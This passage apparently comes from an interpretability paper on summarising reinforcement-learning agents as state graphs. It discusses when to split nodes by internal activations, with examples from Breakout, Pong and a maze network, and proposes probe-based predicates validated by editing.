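A reader learns nothing new about what the agent does from an internal difference that never affects behaviour. Suppose a graph has 20 nodes and we split each one by three irrelevant yes-or-no facts about the network. The graph now has 160 nodes, so a sample of 500 steps gives each node about three steps instead of 25, and the arrows become much less reliable.

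Grouping by activations can easily cause such splits, although it did reveal an emulator bug in *Breakout*. The memory machine for *Pong* had 384 states, even though a single loop was enough to win. In the maze network, replacing the cheese channels sometimes changed the mouse's action even when the cheese was in the same place. These channels therefore also carry other information, and clusters based on them might split on that instead. Taufeeque and colleagues could find no meaning for 21 of their 96 channels, so a node that depended on those would be impossible to label.

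Which states to keep apart depends on what the summary is for:

| Purpose | Keep states apart if |
|---|---|
| Predicting the agent in familiar conditions | its later actions differ in the recordings |
| Predicting it in new conditions | its actions differ when those conditions vary |
| Repairing or controlling the network | changing the internal difference changes behaviour |
| Finding shortcuts in written logs | the actions or results differ, whatever the text says |

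For the third purpose, we could turn a probe's output into a predicate, such as "the agent plans to push this box left". We would split a node by this predicate only if editing the plan changed where the agent went next. The new nodes would have readable labels, and the editing test would exclude facts that a probe can detect but the agent doesn't use. The method requires access to the network, and someone has to guess in advance which concepts the agent might use to plan.
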